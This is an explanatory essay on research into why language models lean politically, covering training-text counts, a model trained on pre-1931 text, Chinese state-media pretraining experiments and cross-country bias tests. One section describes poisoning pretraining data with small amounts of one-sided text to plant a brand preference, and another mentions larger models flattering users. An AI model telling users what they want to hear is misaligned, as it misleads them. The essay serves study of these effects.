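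*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) reports partly different results for C4, another filtered version of Common Crawl. It covered 15 political topics, with language models playing people of different viewpoints as the judges. It also found a strong progressive lean on gender equality, gay rights and abortion, but its economic topics were fairly balanced, whereas in OLMo 2's text opponents of free-market policy outnumber supporters by about three to one. The studies used different topics and judges, so the lean on social questions is better established than that on economic ones.

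To measure the models' stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from online voting guides in seven European countries, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They presented each statement in six versions, including a negation and a reversal, with 12 different instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination. That makes 2,160 answers per statement. For each statement, a model's response r is its share of "agree" answers minus its share of "disagree" answers, leaving out any others. The researchers then combined the statements on each issue, giving more weight to the ones that the model answered consistently:

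issue stance = sum of (|r| × a × r) / sum of |r|

Here a is +1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. Suppose three statements all have a = +1 and a model's responses are 0.9, 0.8 and −0.1. The plain average is 0.53, but the weighted stance is 0.80 because the third response gets little weight, as the model was almost equally likely to agree or disagree.

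### What the correlation shows

Across the eight issues, the models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their training text. Pythia was the exception, with a correlation of 0.66, which was not statistically significant because a correlation across only eight issues has to reach about 0.71 to pass the usual test. Pythia is also an older base model that answers inconsistently, and random answers weaken a correlation. Even a high correlation is very uncertain with so few issues. The standard 95% interval around a single correlation of 0.88 would run from about 0.46 to 0.98.

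A high correlation means that the policies the text supports most are usually the ones that the model supports most. The model could still be much more moderate than its text, or much more one-sided, because the correlation doesn't measure how far each leans. If a model's stance on every issue were exactly half as strong as its text's, or twice as strong, the correlation would still be 1. It also wouldn't change if the model were 0.2 points more supportive of every policy.

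The similar profile may reflect little more than a shared lean to the left. Because half of the policies are left-wing and half right-wing, anything that leans left will tend to score above zero on the first four and below zero on the rest. A hypothetical model that leaned left by the same amount on all eight issues, and had never seen any of this text, would have a correlation of between 0.90 and 0.93 with the three pretraining collections in the table, slightly above the average for the real models. We would therefore also expect a correlation of 0.88 if intelligence had moved the models to the left.

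There are some signs of a closer match on the eight issues. For example, OLMo's answers on law and order were nearly neutral, and the pretraining text on that issue is close to evenly divided. But the comparison is rough. The foreign-policy statements are mostly about the European Union, while the documents on that issue cover subjects such as the Middle East, the war in Ukraine and American trade.

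The collections are also too alike to show which text a model learned from. The stances of any two pretraining collections have an average correlation of 0.96, so a model that matches one will match the others. This similarity suggests that the lean comes from the web itself and not from one developer's choice of filters, but it leaves no right-leaning collection for comparison. Ceron and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the training text causes the models' lean. Showing that requires changing the text and checking whether the model's stances change with it, as some later experiments do.

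A moderate imbalance in the text could plausibly produce a steady lean in the answers. Suppose that two thirds of the documents with a view on some policy support it. A base model that reproduces its text faithfully would support the policy in two thirds of its answers, a stance of +0.33. If post-training then taught the model to always give its most likely answer, it would support the policy every time, a stance of +1. Consistent with this, the base models gave weak and erratic signals, while the later versions of OLMo usually leaned the same way more firmly. Post-training could also add a lean of its own.

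### Supreme Court cases

A better test would use issues on which the text doesn't simply follow party lines. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, came closer by using 32 US Supreme Court cases. For each case, an earlier survey had asked about 1,500 to 2,200 Americans whether they agreed with the ruling. In a case about pandemic limits on church services, 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed with the Court's ruling for the churches.

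Xu and colleagues searched five collections of training text for documents about each case, using keywords such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties. A Llama 3 model rated each document from 1 (strongly against the ruling) to 5 (strongly for it), and the researchers used the average as the collection's position. They then asked eight assistants about every case 30 times and calculated how closely the assistants' positions followed those of the text and the public.

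Only the two OLMo models in the study were known to have been trained on one of the five collections, an earlier version of Dolma. Their answers had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with the positions in that text, which therefore account for about 32% and 40% of the variation in the answers from case to case. Neither model's answers correlated significantly with the views of the public, Democrats or Republicans, and statistical tests confirmed that both models' answers were closer to the text than to the views of any of these groups.

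This partly answers the objection to the eight-issue correlation. If the OLMo models had matched their text only because both leaned left, their answers should also have followed those of Democrats. The result is harder to explain by a general pull toward the left, whether or not that pull comes from intelligence. It suggests that the models learned their positions on specific disputes from what people had written about them.

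The evidence from the other models is weaker. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, a public collection that resembles its training text, and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o also matched three of the collections more closely than the public, but OpenAI has not disclosed its training text. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of its training text, perhaps because much of that text was not in English.

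Llama's ratings of the text also call for caution, because their rank correlation with a person's was 0.68, which is good but far from perfect. If Llama's own opinions affected its ratings, and other models share those opinions, the text and the models would appear more alike than they are. Xu and colleagues found no significant link with OLMo's post-training data, but they found relevant documents there for only 10 to 15 of the 32 cases, too few to rule out a link.

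### Why the text might lean left

Some of the text's political lean could come from who chooses to write. In Capital Gains, Hobart imagines a college senior who is good at understanding taxes and could become either a tax lawyer or a journalist who exposes tax avoidance. A student who wants children and a house in the suburbs has a good reason to choose the law firm, and Hobart thinks conservatives more often want that life. The lawyer will write a few technical documents, while the journalist will publish articles for decades. Small differences in temperament could therefore have a large effect on who produces public text.

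Hobart adds that the effect could reinforce itself. Journalists read more news than other people do, so a foreign correspondent picks up assumptions about domestic politics from colleagues who already lean slightly left. Meanwhile, conservatives who don't treat politics as central to their lives may prefer television and online video to long magazine articles. Those formats leave less text for a model to learn from unless a developer transcribes them.

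He also argues that proposing a change takes more writing than keeping an existing arrangement, which needs little explanation because everyone can see it. Someone who wants a city to run its own grocery stores has to describe how they would work and why they would be cheaper, while someone who is happy with the present supermarkets has little reason to write about them. If the left proposes more changes than the right, it will need more words, even if the two sides have equal numbers of supporters.

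When the right does reply, it may do so in the left's terms. Hobart points out that forty years ago most Americans saw nothing wrong with the absence of gay marriage, and few had reason to write in defense of the status quo. Opponents began to write about gay marriage after supporters had explained why they wanted it. Their articles added conservative text to the record but addressed a question the other side had chosen. A model trained on both sides' writing would learn from text that frames gay marriage as a proposed right to accept or reject.

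Hobart also suggests that some conservative knowledge never becomes text. A parent who raises a child well, or a priest who applies an old teaching to a new case, relies on experience and on the reputation of an institution. A model can learn the teaching from text, but not much about the judgment of the person who applies it.

Hobart mostly argues for these effects without testing them, and the evidence for them is uneven. Educated people are more often liberal, which is well documented, and they presumably write more of what is on the web. The 74 left-leaning outlets out of 94 also fit his account of who becomes a journalist, but an outlet's politics don't show why its staff took their jobs, so the idea that career choices explain the imbalance is still a conjecture. The idea about unwritten conservative knowledge is also a conjecture, and it is especially hard to test because there is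 no text to examine.

If arguing for change takes more words, the text should lean less to the left on issues where the right wants change. The counts by issue allow a rough check. Migration fits, since people who want tighter borders are often demanding a new policy, and the pretraining text is nearly balanced there. Free-market policy fits badly, because deregulation and privatization are also changes that supporters would need to explain, yet in OLMo 2's text opponents outnumber supporters by three to one. Perhaps most of the opposing documents complain about markets as they are, in which case the opponents are the ones asking for change, but the published counts don't show whether they do.

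The evidence is mixed on whether each side adopts the other's framing. Left- and right-leaning documents in Dolma 3 share 16 of their 20 most common topics, so both sides write about largely the same subjects. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found clear differences in wording between websites popular with Democrats and those popular with Republicans. The Democratic sites more often used "people" and "rights" near the word "transgender", while the Republican sites more often used "children", "women" and "school". The phrase "pro life" was also typical of the Republican sites. Conservatives may be answering questions that progressives raised, but they often do so in their own words. Showing who raised a subject first would require dated documents.

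Some traditions have also produced large bodies of writing. Hobart himself mentions English common law, the Talmud and Catholic doctrine, which keep growing as people interpret new cases in the light of old rules. He adds that economics has given conservatives precise arguments about prices and incentives. Christianity and business are two of the topics that are common only in Dolma 3's right-leaning documents. Even so, the right has written less of the explicitly political text in these collections.

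Publishers also affect what models are trained on, since websites can ask AI companies not to collect their text. This favors the right, because right-leaning news outlets make that request least often. By September 2025, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 58% of politically neutral outlets had asked OpenAI not to collect their pages, compared with 20% of left-leaning outlets and 4% of right-leaning ones. In FineWeb, another collection based on Common Crawl, the share of strongly partisan right-wing content rose from 19.3% in the 2020 release to 24.8% in the 2025 release, while the left-wing share rose from 18.9% to 22.4%.

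On this measure the two sides are nearly equal, with the right slightly ahead, which seems to contradict the counts by Ceron and colleagues. But these figures are based on the reputations of whole outlets, and a neutral outlet can publish an article that a labeler would place on the left. They also leave out the many unrated sites where people discuss politics. The trend still fits poorly with a simple version of the training explanation, since newer models have tended to lean further left while partisan news in this collection has shifted slightly to the right. However, news is only a small part of the training text, and developers can also buy it. The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and Le Monde all block other AI companies' crawlers but allow OpenAI's under licensing agreements, so the mix of news in a commercial model's training text may differ from the mix in any public collection.

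## Changing the training text: books from before 1931 and state media

If a model's politics come from its training text, a model trained on very different text should give different political answers. The cleanest test is to train two models that differ only in their text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a pair that comes close to this.

### A model of 1930 and its modern twin

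The historical model, talkie, has 13 billion weights. It learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, in books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court judgments. Levine and colleagues chose that cutoff because works from 1930 and earlier are in the public domain in the United States. Apart from some later material included by accident, the text contains nothing about the New Deal, the Second World War, the civil rights movement or the sexual revolution.

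The modern twin has the same architecture (the same arrangement of weights) and was trained with the same amount of computation, but on FineWeb, the collection of recent web pages. Unlike most of the comparisons so far, this one changes little besides the text, so the text would be by far the most likely reason for any difference in opinion between the twins' answers.

The twin does better on standard tests, although the two models are about equal in basic language understanding and arithmetic. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 only halves the gap. Part of the reason is that all the old text had to be transcribed from paper. In trials by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple clean-up rules raised this to about 70%.

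The two collections differ in more than age. Editors and publishers chose most of what survives from before 1931, whereas almost anyone can post on the web. If the twin models disagreed about trade unions, for example, the cause might be when the texts were written or who could get published.

Levine and colleagues compared the twins' abilities but not their social or political views, and nobody else seems to have published that comparison. A fairly cheap way to do it would be to give both base models the same unfinished sentences about divorce, strikes or immigration and compare the probabilities of approving and disapproving words.

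### Twelve moral judgments

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to that experiment, though it was designed to study participants' beliefs. In it, 240 people in the United States and Britain talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5, a much larger modern model, and then predicted its moral judgments. The study tested whether contact with the values of 1930 would weaken the common belief that people used to be more moral, and it did. Participants rated how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good on a seven-point scale. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5.

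To run the prediction game, Yakura and colleagues needed to know where each model stood. They started from several hundred old survey questions and kept twelve, eight of them from Gallup polls that began between 1936 and 1969 and four from the General Social Survey. The subjects are:

- the death penalty, spanking, euthanasia and police permits for buying guns
- contraception, abortion, sex before marriage and same-sex relations
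- interracial marriage, openly gay teachers, married women's paid work and women in high political office

The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence with no moral words in it, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is". They asked each model for a one-word judgment, then for a reason of at most twelve words. They collected 25 random answers and the single most probable one, and from these picked one coherent, non-circular answer as the model's official position on that question. They favored the side the model had taken most often and did not edit the wording.

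The paper prints three of talkie's answers in full. The first is that the death penalty for murder is "justifiable" because no punishment is too severe for so dreadful a crime. The second is that spanking is "justifiable" because it stops the child from doing worse, although the sampled answers on spanking and on euthanasia fell on both sides. The third is that marriage between people of different races is "unsuccessful" because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". This third answer is closer to a prediction than to a moral judgment, but a current chatbot would be unlikely to give it.

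GPT-5.5 took the opposite side on ten of the twelve items. The paper doesn't print GPT-5.5's wording or name the two items on which the models agreed, so only its position on the death penalty can be compared directly with other evidence. In the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5 argued against the death penalty. In 94 of 300 trial answers, GPT-5.5 commented on the question without taking a position, so the researchers restricted it to two options. Its positions are therefore forced choices of the kind Röttger and colleagues warned about.

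### What the comparison leaves open

The choice of questions made disagreement likely, so ten disagreements out of twelve is less striking than it sounds. Yakura and colleagues ranked the General Social Survey questions by how far public opinion had moved since the first survey, and chose those with the largest shifts. They describe the twelve items as a sample of contested moral positions, not of morality in general. The items cover gun permits, euthanasia, the death penalty, family, sex, race and the role of women. None is about taxes, welfare or trade, where the politics of 1930 would be at least as interesting because a model's training text would have included plenty of socialism from the newspapers of that time.

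Two other flaws would tend to hide a difference between the eras. One is leakage, where modern text enters the historical collection through misdated documents or through introductions and footnotes added later. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion weights, could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the larger version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Leaked text should make talkie's values look more modern.

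The other flaw is that talkie's post-training used modern models. Levine and colleagues took its first example answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar old books. For the next stage they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate how well talkie followed instructions, and its average score rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They finished with example conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this kind of training, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in numbered lists, like a modern web article. If talkie also picked up Claude's views on marriage or punishment, that would have moved its answers closer to GPT-5.5's, yet talkie and GPT-5.5 still ended up on opposite sides of most items.

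This second flaw may not have affected the twelve judgments. One appendix of the paper says the historical model has no instruction tuning, but another calls the version in the study instruction-tuned. If the answers came from the base model, Claude did not influence them.

The answers talkie gives also don't show what people believed in 1930. Yakura and colleagues compared them with the oldest available results for the eight Gallup questions, and talkie agreed with the majority on five. Tossing a coin for each question would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls are from later decades, and the people who wrote and published before 1931 were not a cross-section of the public. If the training explanation is right, a model should reflect the views of those writers rather than those of the public, so a poor match with the polls isn't evidence against that explanation. Testing whether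 talkie has the values of its text would still require counting the positions in that text, as Ceron and colleagues did for OLMo.

The largest problem with the comparison is that GPT-5.5 is far more capable than talkie and was also trained on different text, so either difference could explain the result. Talkie seems to show that a fluent model can have moral positions quite unlike those of today's chatbots, but it doesn't show whether a highly capable model can.

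### Whether the historical model is simply too weak

Someone who believes that intelligence leads to left-leaning values can say that talkie repeats the prejudices of its era because it can't reason well enough to reject them. Talkie is certainly weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the paper's own historical model, TypewriterLM, and two modern base models on ARC and HellaSwag. ARC has an easy and a hard set of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short text. Guessing gives about 25% on HellaSwag and on each ARC set.

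| Base model | Weights | Latest text | ARC easy | ARC hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

These scores put talkie slightly ahead of a model from 2019 and far behind a small recent one, although the tests favor models that know modern science and modern English. When Levine and colleagues showed talkie examples of computer programs, which did not exist in 1930, the only correct programs it wrote were single lines or small changes to the examples. Talkie also seems better at imitating its sources than at reasoning about them on *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past. It struggles even to fill in missing passages, but it beats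 other open models and GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical setting.

The reply is reasonable, but it means the intelligence explanation would apply only above some level of ability. Modern models that are also weak by today's standards, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, leaned left in the German election test. If weak models can't reason their way out of the opinions in their text, these models' lean must have come from text or tuning. Defenders of the intelligence explanation would need to say roughly what level of ability it requires. Otherwise they could dismiss every historical model as too weak.

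A series of twins at increasing sizes would be a better test than any single strong model. Suppose researchers asked each pair the same questions and calculated

gap = (modern twin's lean to the left) − (historical twin's lean to the left)

with "left" meaning the same thing for both twins. If intelligence moves models toward particular values whatever they learn from, the gap should shrink as the twins grow, mostly because the historical twin moves left. If only the text matters, the gap should stay about the same. The mixed view predicts that it widens, because larger models express their text more reliably. To take invented numbers, suppose the modern text leans left by 20 points, the old text leans right by 10, and a model expresses the lean of its text 40% of the time when small and 90% of the time when large. The gap would then grow from 0.4 × 30 = 12 points to 0.9 × 30 = 27.

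A large historical model's training text would include early arguments for moral positions common today, which makes the test fairer than it may sound. Cesare Beccaria argued against the death penalty in 1764, and John Stuart Mill argued for women's equality in *The Subjection of Women* in 1869. Such arguments were in print alongside the majority's, so a model that can tell good arguments from bad should increasingly side with them if they are better.

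The conversations in the study by Yakura and colleagues also suggest a more specific test. Participants often noticed that talkie's judgments about particular groups contradicted its endorsement of equality in the abstract. A model that reasons better should detect this too, but it could resolve the contradiction by giving up either those judgments or the general principle, and consistency alone doesn't determine which. If larger historical models reliably kept the principle, that would be some of the best evidence yet for the intelligence explanation, but if they defended racial hierarchy more consistently, that would come close to refuting it.

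Levine and colleagues planned to release a historical model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model as capable as the original ChatGPT. Comparing that model with GPT-3.5, which was behind the original ChatGPT, would be informative because GPT-3.5 was on the left under all ten wordings that Röttger and colleagues tried. The historical model would still be far less capable than the best current models, and the supply of old text limits how much it could improve. Further training on mathematics and logic puzzles might get past this limit by improving the model's reasoning without adding modern opinions.

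Other historical models could help separate the effect of the text's era from other influences. Ranke-4B, a family of models built by economic historians, has versions of the same size with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946, so researchers could check whether the answers change with the date. Luo and colleagues avoid much of the influence of modern raters by tuning TypewriterLM on answers made almost entirely of words from old source passages. Kocur (2026) trained Polish models with up to 349 million weights on text from 1800 to 1918, and warns in *Wieszcz-XIX* that they reproduce the prejudice of the period, including antisemitic statements. Models that small have little ability to weigh arguments, so their prejudice shows only that the text contained it.

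### Adding partisan and state-scripted text

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most experiments have instead continued pretraining an existing model on slanted text. An early example is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* by Shangbin Feng and colleagues (2023). They further trained RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small and already old models, on news articles and Reddit posts from the left, the center or the right. The models' positions on the Political Compass Test generally moved toward the politics of the added text, though mostly by small amounts. Neither model could hold a useful conversation, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but it established the method of starting from the same model, changing the added text and measuring the resulting politics.

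*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied that method to Chinese government news. Chinese newspapers regularly print articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department, and the researchers had about 530,000 of them. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included very little Chinese text, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of a single type: scripted articles, unscripted articles from state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or general Chinese web pages.

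Every version then had the same English post-training. Waight and colleagues asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer or the original model's was more favorable to the Chinese government. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the new model's answer about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model's answer was picked almost 80% of the time.

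All three kinds of text made the answers more favorable, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. The comparison with unscripted news rules out the simpler explanation that any Chinese news about the government would have had the same effect. Waight and colleagues illustrate the differences with the question "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the version trained on web pages both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news denied it and described the system as a hybrid, and the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

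This is the clearest causal evidence so far that training text can change a model's political answers while its size stays the same. The change also spread to other languages, including English, and was strongest in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese.

The experiment differs from ordinary training in one important way. A model tends to be influenced most by what it learned last, and here the slanted articles came at the end of pretraining, whereas a developer would normally mix them with everything else. The win rate also measures how often an answer is more favorable, but not by how much. The team did get similar results with Llama 3.1 and with an absolute scale of favorability. Support for a government is also different from a position on the left or the right. The result is still relevant to the two explanations, because the model's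 view of a contested political question followed the text. It moved toward the official position of an authoritarian state, and people who hold the popular version of the intelligence explanation would not expect better-informed models to move that way.

### Chinese state media and commercial models

Llama 2 is a weak model by current standards, so the objection to talkie applies here too. Commercial models are more capable, but outsiders can't retrain them. Waight and colleagues therefore looked for signs that ordinary training had already had the same effect on those models.

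The researchers first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection based on Common Crawl, for documents that shared long passages with scripted articles or with news from a party study app. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked official sites would still collect most of the material. When given the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from this material, commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic could complete between 3% and 10% of them, which suggests the phrases were in their training data.

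A model draws most heavily on text in the language of the question, so if state media had affected the commercial models, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in both languages, translated so that the assistants couldn't tell the original language. When the questions were about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favorable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for other questions, which is close to chance. The team found the same pattern with questions that real users had put to ChatGPT and to Chinese question-and-answer sites.

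The gap between languages was larger in larger models:

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet: 68.8% | Claude Opus: 88.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5: 72.6% | GPT-4o: 84.0% |

The figures show how often an AI judge rated the answer to the Chinese question as the more favorable one. They rose as models improved, as expected under the mixed view. If greater capability made models less susceptible to propaganda, the figures should have fallen.

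The rise could have other explanations. The measure compares two answers, so it would also go up if the larger models had become more critical of China in English and had not changed in Chinese. More consistent answers would raise it too, even if the underlying difference were the same. Larger models may also be adapting more to the user. In the older Anthropic study by Perez and colleagues, they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and a model might assume that somebody writing in Chinese would prefer an answer favorable to China.

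A study by Waight and colleagues helps address part of this last objection. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Denmark, and asked models about each country in that language and in English. For countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language were more favorable to the government than answers in English. For countries with a free press, there was little difference, and sometimes a slight one in the other direction. The team found the same pattern when it repeated the comparison with newer models. If models were only flattering the speakers of each language, it is unclear why they would flatter Turkmens more than Danes. The pattern is still a correlation, however, and countries with less press freedom differ from the others in many ways.

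The developer's choices can matter more than the language. DeepSeek's R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, in both Chinese and English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models discuss Taiwan's sovereignty, found a DeepSeek model more biased toward Beijing's position in English than in Chinese, by 40 percentage points. Based on the pretraining text alone, we would expect the opposite, since state media make up a larger part of the Chinese text. The result is still compatible with the training explanation as a whole, which includes tuning. The study suggests that the developer may have tuned the English answers for foreign audiences, but it calls this speculative.

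Researchers could now repeat the Llama experiment with material from many other governments. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) provides 118 million articles from state media in many languages. If text from a socialist government moved a model left on economics, and text from a conservative religious government moved the same model right on family law, that would be much more direct evidence about political lean than a single case about attitudes to China.

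### Traces of one-sided text during pretraining

Continued pretraining adds the slanted text after the original pretraining data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) mixed it in from the beginning, which is closer to how models are trained on opinions from the web. "Propaganda" in the title refers to the mass distribution of text. The text favored one company over a competitor (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna) and wasn't political.

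Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes from scratch on ordinary web text in which 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens came from short passages favoring one of the companies. They tested each model on pairs of new sentences, identical except for swapped company names, and recorded which version the model assigned a higher probability. A model with no preference would choose the favored company about half the time. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with a model of the same size trained without the added text.

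| Weights | Base model, 0.001% added | Base model, 0.1% added | After post-training, 0.1% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Added passages making up one token in a thousand were enough to raise the base models' preference for a company from just over 50% to more than 70%. The surplus of left-leaning documents in the public pretraining collections involves far more text. But those collections also include many right-leaning documents, whereas the added passages all agreed and each model saw the same 40 repeatedly. The experiment shows that a small amount of text can create a preference, but it doesn't measure how large a preference the web's own imbalance creates.

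At the lowest dose, larger base models seem to absorb more of the slant, as the mixed view predicts. However, Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per weight, so the largest model was trained on 20 times as many slanted tokens as the smallest, and this alone could explain the rise. At the highest dose, where even the smallest model was trained on many slanted tokens, size made almost no difference. The base model results don't suggest that larger models were better at ignoring one-sided claims, though even the largest has only a tenth as many weights as talkie.

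Most of the preference disappeared after Graf and colleagues post-trained the models on ordinary chat and safety examples, which included none of the slanted passages. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect (7.4 of 18.6 points), while the two largest kept less than 15%. A defender of the intelligence explanation might say that the larger models corrected a bias once they had learned to act as assistants. But post-training may simply move larger models further from the style of web text in which they had learned the preference, and the results fit either explanation. Post-training might also affect a political lean quite differently, because chat and safety examples rarely compare Boeing with Airbus but often deal with discrimination, stereotypes and other subjects that divide the left from the right.

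## Before and after post-training: seven pairs of models

Ordinary post-training removed most of the preference for Boeing or Pfizer that small models had picked up from planted text. Post-training can also add preferences that a base model doesn't show. Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent of Duke University looked for these by comparing seven base models with the assistants their developers had built from them. Their paper, *It's the humans, not the data*, is about favoritism toward countries rather than toward the left or the right, but the same comparison would work for any kind of preference.

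The two models in each pair have the same size and pretraining text, so any difference in their results comes either from post-training or from a test that works better on one model than on the other.

### Conflicts between two countries

Three of the developers are Western (Mistral in France, Meta and Google in the United States) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI). All the models have between 7 and 9 billion weights.

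Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short scenarios about conflicts such as border skirmishes, cyberattacks and trade disputes. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A blames a navigation error, and B calls the intrusion deliberate. The researchers filled the two roles with every pairing of eight countries: China, the United States, France, Japan, Australia, Canada, Indonesia and Venezuela. The model then had to choose A or B.

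A model might favor whichever country comes first, or whichever one is defending itself. Bladon and Bent therefore had each country play both roles and averaged the results over both orders. They also asked both which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. A model that really favors China should pick China for the first question and its opponent for the second.

In many scenarios the answers didn't reverse reliably, so the main analysis uses only the 31 of 79 in which they reversed for at least 70% of model-language combinations. With a cut-off of 50%, which keeps 75 scenarios, the effects were in the same direction.

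### From −0.15 to +2.91

The paper measures preferences in log-odds:

log-odds for China = ln(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

A score of zero means even odds of siding with China, and each additional point multiplies those odds by about 2.7. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is not significantly different from zero and corresponds to choosing China about 46% of the time. The tuned version scored +2.91, which corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1, or choosing China about 95% of the time. The paper describes this as an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is the tuned version's odds. The score rose by 3.06 points, which multiplied the odds by about 21.

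| Model (developer's country) | Base | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (China) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (China) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (China) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (China) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 (United States) | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 |
| Gemma 4 (United States) | about −0.25 | −1.01 | about −0.75 |
| Mistral 7B (France) | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

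The figures marked "about" follow from the paper's averages. Positive numbers mean a model favors China. If we count opposition to China as the Western developers' side, six of the seven models moved toward their developer's side.

Better knowledge of world affairs is unlikely to explain these preferences. Bladon and Bent repeated the test with invented countries, about which there are no facts to know. Qwen favored Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" (+0.88) and disfavored English-sounding "Bretherland" (−1.03), while Mistral had the opposite preference.

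### How firm the pattern is

A count of six out of seven could easily be luck. Seven coin tosses give at least six heads in 8 of 128 sequences, or 6.25% of the time, and counting six or more tails as well doubles this to 12.5%, the paper's p = 0.125. A second test, which also accounts for the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032.

That second figure depends on two pairs with doubtful base scores. GLM's base model had strong preferences between countries, unlike the other base models, and may already have been trained on example answers before its release. Mistral's base model gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score leaves out nearly everything it was likely to write. With only the other five pairs, the second test gives a p-value of about 0.17.

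Several tuned models also ended up close to neutral. Baichuan's final score was not significantly different from zero, and GLM's was slightly below it. Only Qwen clearly favored China, scoring above +4 against Japan, the United States and France but only +0.78 against Indonesia.

The answer format also affected the measurements. GLM always began its reply with a new line, and Yi often began with a bracket, so at first the researchers measured the wrong token. Yi's shift appeared to favor China until they supplied the bracket themselves. When the models explained their reasoning before answering, Qwen's score fell to +0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1, while Gemma's moved further against China, from −1.01 to −4.65. The direction of most preferences was more consistent than their size.

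Forcing models to choose could exaggerate these preferences. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) let models answer that two countries' accounts of a historical event were equally correct or equally wrong, but still found clear bias in tuned models.

Qwen's result is still the strongest, because both versions nearly always answered in the required format. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may hold preferences their test doesn't draw out. They also can't tell whether any developer intended these shifts. Training a model to be helpful or to avoid harmful answers could change its view of countries as a side effect.

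### The language of the prompt

Bladon and Bent also gave the models the full scenarios in Chinese and French. In Chinese, five of the seven tuned models shifted toward China, Mistral the most (+2.64), but Qwen and Baichuan shifted away from it.

The base models responded more consistently, with all seven moving toward China by between 0.06 and 0.81 points. If each model were equally likely to move in either direction, all seven would move the same way only 1.6% of the time. The tuned models moved 0.20 points further on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results suggest that much of the language effect existed before post-training, as the work on Chinese state media would predict. The translations, made by Anthropic's Claude, could also be responsible, because a slight change in tone would affect every model.

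Switching from English to French had the largest effects on Qwen's score for China, which fell by 2.02 points, and Mistral's score for France, which rose from −1.46 to +0.45. The paper calls Mistral the only tuned model to favor France in any language, but one of its tables gives positive scores in French for five others, including +0.57 for Gemma. Mistral chose A or B far more readily in French than in English, so part of the rise in its score may come from the test working better in French.

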